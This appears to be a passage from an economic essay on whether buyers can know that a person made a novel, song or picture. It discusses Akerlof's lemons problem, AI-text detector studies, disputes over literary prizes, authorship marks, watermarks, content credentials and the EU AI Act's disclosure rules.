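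The evidence from books falls in between and is the hardest to interpret. AI novels have real readers, but the books weren't labeled as AI-generated, so their sales can't show whether readers would knowingly accept an AI novel. Much the same is true of The Velvet Sundown's first million listeners. Buyers at the art auctions knew AI was involved, and many came for that reason, so those prices can't show what happens when AI work competes with ordinary paintings.

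Amazon could provide much better evidence with information it already collects. If it showed authors' AI disclosures to shoppers in a few genres first, researchers could compare sales there with sales in other genres, much as Goldberg and Lam compared tennis balls with Starbucks. The result would depend on how many authors had answered Amazon truthfully.

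## Whether buyers can know that a person made the work

A seller gains from presenting a novel as human work whether or not a person wrote it, and readers often can't tell if one did. If enough sellers lie, buyers who care about human origin will stop paying extra for it, even when the author is honest.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. Sellers know which of their cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers can't tell. Buyers therefore offer a price between the value of a good car and the value of a lemon. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

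De Cooman's *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* extends the argument to art, where a lemon is a work with a false origin, though it may be beautiful. *Salvator Mundi* sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by a student of Leonardo da Vinci, and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo. Restorers worked on the painting between the two sales, but most of the increase in price came from the new attribution.

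The earlier pricing model can show what false labels cost an honest seller. In that model, AI songs are free, a human song costs 2 dollars to supply, and θ, the value a buyer puts on human origin, ranges from 0 to 10 dollars. Suppose only half the songs sold as human are human, and nobody can tell which.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting what she is paying for, so the label is worth only θ ÷ 2 to her. These values run from 0 to 5.
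2. At a price of p, the share of people who buy is (5 − p) ÷ 5.
3. An honest seller makes p − 2 on each sale, so the profit per potential buyer is (p − 2) × (5 − p) ÷ 5.
4. This is zero at prices of 2 and 5 and highest halfway between them, at 3.5. At that price 30 per cent of people buy, and the profit is 1.5 × 0.3, or 0.45.

The same steps work for other shares of honest labels.

| Songs sold as human that are human | Best price | Share who buy | Profit per potential buyer |
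|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 75% | 4.75 | 37% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 30% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 10% | 0.03 |

At 20 per cent or below, an honest seller can't make a profit. These figures also ignore customers lost to impostors. At a price of 3.50, the honest seller keeps 1.50 from each sale, while someone passing off a free AI song as human-made keeps all 3.50. Honest sellers are therefore likely to leave first, which makes the label even less reliable.

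AI authorship can be harder to discover than a defect in a used car. A defective car eventually breaks down, but a listener may play an AI song for years without finding out that AI made it. However, as De Cooman points out, buyers who don't care about a work's origin lose nothing.

### Why sellers hide AI, and the ghostwriting comparison

When Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* appeared in 2023, its director said that AI had generated the pictures in the opening credits. Viewers called the use of AI unethical and lazy, and Marvel soon described it as just one of its artists' tools. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, Jacob Noti-Victor (2025) uses the episode to explain why producers don't disclose their use of AI. They want to avoid the disclosure penalty, and if they admit that material is purely generated, they may be unable to use copyright to stop others from copying it.

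Some authors deliberately hide their use of AI. The romance novelist Coral Hart told The Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. The same item reports that she advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes her comparing herself to authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Readers have bought ghostwritten books for generations, and American law doesn't require publishers to name the ghostwriter.

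Noti-Victor thinks AI is different from ghostwriting. He cites evidence that many consumers strongly prefer human work and feel deceived when a seller hides the use of AI. He also argues that reading is a social activity that depends on the author and reader both being human, as they still are with a ghostwriter.

Whether Hart's comparison works depends on what the reader wanted. A fan who buys a memoir for contact with a celebrity may feel cheated by either a ghostwriter or a model. A romance reader who wants a human author, but doesn't care which one, gets that from a ghostwriter but not from a model. A reader who follows a pen name because its books reliably end in a wedding may get what she wants from either. Hart's argument works for that last reader, but a seller who doesn't disclose that she used a model can't know how many of her readers are like that.

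### How well detectors work

If a detector could reliably identify AI work, buyers wouldn't have to take honest sellers at their word. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested whether general-purpose models can do this. They gave each model one text at a time, with no web access, and asked who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. All 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, judged a sample of 860 texts. Ten of them also judged the full set of 36,427 stories, essays, news articles and other documents.

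On the full set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialist detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, and Pangram flagged none. On the smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly 55 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94 per cent. Checking a thousand documents cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 at Pangram's standard price.

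The models did worse when a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or edited the prose. The six leading models got 77 to 81 per cent of these texts right. One reason is that Desai and colleagues counted any human text edited by AI as AI prose, however light the edit. In the lightest edits in one collection, a typical text had only 2 per cent of its words changed. Most people would still call a 1,000-word story with 20 altered words a human story, so classifying it as human is hardly a mistake. Pangram doesn't label a text as AI-assisted until the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers didn't score Pangram on these texts.

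These texts can also contain misleading clues. For example, when a model polishes a student's 2015 essay, the original date may remain in the text. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first language models. When it used that argument on texts that expressed human ideas in AI prose, its accuracy fell from 80 to 35 per cent.

The rate of false accusations may be higher outside these collections. Carbon flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, though AI may have written some of those it flagged. A prize that received 7,800 human stories could expect about one false accusation at the rate found in these collections, and 39 at 0.5 per cent.

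Bradley Emi, one of the study's twelve authors, works at Pangram Labs, so the company has an interest in the results. The finding that general models match Pangram at less than a tenth of the price does little to help the company. But the study relies on Pangram's labels for recent articles whose authorship nobody has established, so those results show agreement with Pangram but not necessarily accuracy.

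In the pricing example, a detector this good would nearly solve the problem. Suppose that 50 of every 100 novels sold as human-written are AI-generated, and a shop removes those the detector flags. All 50 human novels and 1.5 of the AI ones remain, so 97 per cent of the novels on sale are human-written, and the honest seller's profit rises from 0.45 to 1.53. But cheats can switch to models that are harder to detect. An earlier version of Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of passages from models that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on a single author's books. If cheats used such models and detectors did no better, 48.5 of the AI novels would remain and the profit would be 0.47, almost as low as with no detector.

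Desai and colleagues also found that models can often identify the human author of a text. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 per cent of recent stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. A publisher could use this to help confirm that a famous novelist wrote a new manuscript, unless someone had trained a model to imitate her. The method wouldn't help new authors, who need such proof more.

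The evidence for music and pictures is thinner. Researchers at Deezer reported in 2025 that a detector they had trained correctly classified 99.8 per cent of test tracks, but they warned that altered recordings and unfamiliar music generators could defeat it. Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of a music company, writes in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) that no detector of human singing is worth trusting, though she gives no test results. In 2023 Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues found a similar problem with image detectors, which failed to recognize pictures from diffusion models when they had been trained on pictures from an older type of generator.

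### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused Jamir Nazir, the Trinidadian writer who won for the Caribbean, of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove". *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged his story and two by other writers as involving at least some AI.

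*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said the magazine had shown the story to Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also pointed to passages that seemed too oddly specific for a model. Rausing warned that its answer might reflect AI bias and that perhaps nobody would ever know the truth. Many people mocked *Granta* for asking a chatbot. Desai and colleagues say *Granta* was only a few months early, but their results are for later models, so they can't show that Claude's answer in May was right.

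The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, didn't use AI detectors on the entries. Its head, Razmi Farook (2026), explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the entries were unpublished and that uploading them raised questions of consent and ownership. She said that all the shortlisted writers had stated they didn't use AI, and that the Foundation had to rely on "the principle of trust".

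The Foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, time-stamped files and notes, again without using AI tools. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the stories. Nazir went on to win the overall prize from 7,806 entries, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

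A detector analyses only the finished story, whereas the Foundation saw how it had developed and could question the writer. This is better evidence about an individual writer, and it supported Nazir. But the Foundation had an interest in defending its award, and its statement describes the drafts without reproducing them, so sceptics can't check them.

A similar dispute followed in October, when *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza's story, which won the Caine Prize for African Writing. He denied using AI. The prize hired a forensic investigator, who analysed the metadata of four drafts representing up to 27 hours of work. The review found no evidence of AI use and confirmed the award.

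According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the accusations racist. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors mistook the work of non-native English speakers for AI text. That study predates the detector Pangram, and NPR reports that most later studies found no such errors by Pangram. *The Atlantic* reports that Pangram rated the Caine Prize's 25 previous winners as fully human, which counts against the idea that it mistakes African fiction in general for AI text. But even an unbiased detector will lead to disproportionate accusations against Black writers if people mainly run it on their stories.

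### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It sold well enough for Hachette to publish it in Britain and plan an American edition for spring 2026. Many readers had begun to suspect that AI had written it. According to The Washington Times (2026), Hachette cancelled the American edition in March 2026, a day after The New York Times gave it evidence that AI had generated the text. Hachette also withdrew the British edition.

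Hachette told reporters it had been investigating for weeks. According to Futurism, Hachette requires authors to submit original work and disclose any use of AI, so it may have regarded the matter partly as a breach of contract. Ballard denies using AI herself and says an editor she hired for the self-published version used it.

Hachette's decision doesn't establish that Ballard is wrong, since a publisher can drop a book simply because it no longer trusts the text. Her account could be true even if AI wrote some of the book. If it is, she faced a lemons problem herself, because she paid for human editing but couldn't see how the editor did it. An author in that position could declare in good faith that her book was human-written and be mistaken.

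In Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages publishing has more questions than answers* (2026), the literary agent Hannah Bowman says the industry's greatest danger is mistrust between publishers and authors and between readers and publishers. Authors have started to prepare for accusations. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens said in November that AI had not written her novel *Wild Horse Country* and that she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it.

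### Declarations

Several writers' organizations now offer a mark that authors can put on their books to declare that a person wrote them. The Authors Guild in the United States launched one in 2025, followed by the Society of Authors in Britain in March 2026 and the Writers' Union of Canada in November. These marks rely on the author's promise and don't prove that it is true.

The British "Human Authored" mark also covers less than its name suggests. It rules out AI-generated text but allows AI for every other purpose, including ideas, planning and research. Waring (2026), in *Should we label books as written by humans?*, finds this disturbing. A novelist could get the plot, the characters and the twist from a model, write every sentence herself and still use the logo honestly. That would satisfy Ted Chiang's concern for small choices, but might disappoint a reader who wanted to know how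 another person imagines the world.

Anyone can declare for free that a person made a work, so a cheat can do it as easily as an honest author. By the logic of Spence's signalling theory, buyers can learn something from the declaration only if lying is expensive. Suppose a cheat earns an extra $10,000 by passing off AI novels as human-written, and one cheat in twenty gets caught. Getting caught would then have to cost more than $200,000 for cheating to lose money on average. A cheat who can switch to a new pen name risks much less than that.

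Zhu likewise says that "Human-First" labels in music become more tempting to fake as they become more valuable. She proposes a neutral definition of human-made music. She also wants distributors to ask artists detailed questions when they upload a song, under a contract that lets the distributor close the account of anyone who lies. Detailed questions would at least distinguish artists who use an AI mastering tool from those who use a synthetic lead singer. But Amazon already asks authors to disclose AI use when they upload a book, and shoppers never see the answers.

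### Records of the work

Drafts and time stamps make it more work to lie about authorship. They show that files existed in a certain order, and perhaps how long someone worked on them. They can't show where the sentences came from, because a cheat could retype a model's story over several weeks or ask the model for rougher early versions. De Cooman similarly argues that a film of a painter at work is useful evidence, while a film of a novelist typing proves almost nothing. Interviews help, since an author who wrote a story can usually explain why they moved a scene or cut a character, though a cheat could rehearse answers.

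Content credentials are a more technical record. A camera or editing program attaches a signed note to a file, recording which device or software made it and how people edited it. Anyone can check whether the note has changed since it was signed. But an accurate note can still mislead. If someone photographs an AI picture on a good screen, the note will correctly record that a camera took the photograph. The note can also be false. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture that it hadn't taken. Many websites also strip these notes from uploaded files, so a missing credential is weak evidence about who made a picture.

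Watermarks instead mark what AI has made. A generator can hide a pattern in a picture or a recording, or slightly favour certain words in a text. A work with the pattern is probably AI-generated, but one without it could come from a person or from a model that doesn't add a watermark. People can run open models on their own computers and turn the watermark off.

### Legal duties to disclose

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on marks of this kind. Writing for Art Basel in July 2026, Anny Shaw explained the rules days before most of the Act was due to apply on 2 August. Companies that provide generators must put machine-readable marks in their output. Organizations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, sound or video made or altered with AI that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Galleries and auction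 houses therefore don't have to label every AI picture they show, and any required label can be discreet.

This leaves out most of the works in dispute. The Act's separate rule for published text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so a romance novel needs no label. Eddie Dalton, the AI soul singer, probably isn't a deepfake, because he doesn't resemble any particular person. The European rules are meant mainly to stop people from mistaking invented events for real ones, and they do much less to help a listener who wants to know whether a singer is a real person.

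Noti-Victor suggests using existing American law to make it riskier to hide the use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission could act against sellers who mislead buyers about a work's origin. Courts could also apply the doctrine of copyright misuse to owners who claim rights over AI-generated material that belongs to the public. Owners found to have done this couldn't enforce their rights even in the human-made parts of the work. That risk would deter a film studio with valuable rights more than someone who publishes a new book every week and never expects to sue. The doctrine also works only if someone can show that AI made the material.

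### Human washing

Some works composed by AI pass every physical test of human origin. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*, from December 2026, describes customers who generate a picture and pay an artist to remake it by hand, sometimes through a company called Art & See. The article connects this with "human washing", a term for brands profiting from the appeal of human craft, sometimes while hiding their own use of AI.

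These customers know the pictures are AI-generated because they generated them themselves. Some were already happy with the AI version but still wanted a person to work on it. They are therefore paying for human work on an image they could have printed cheaply, though they also get a real painting rather than a print.

Someone who sells such a painting as the artist's own invention misleads the buyer. The brushmarks and signature would be genuine, and so would a film of the artist at the easel. Even an honest "hand-painted" label would leave out what a buyer interested in the artist's imagination most wants to know, which is whether the artist conceived the picture.

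De Cooman suggests borrowing a rule from customs law, under which goods made in several countries count as coming from the country where they last underwent substantial processing. For art, he would allow the "human-made" label only when the person's contribution was substantial compared with the machine's. That would exclude an AI picture that someone had touched up, but it doesn't settle the case of an artist who completely repaints a picture composed by a model, because buyers may disagree about whether they were paying for the painting or the composition.
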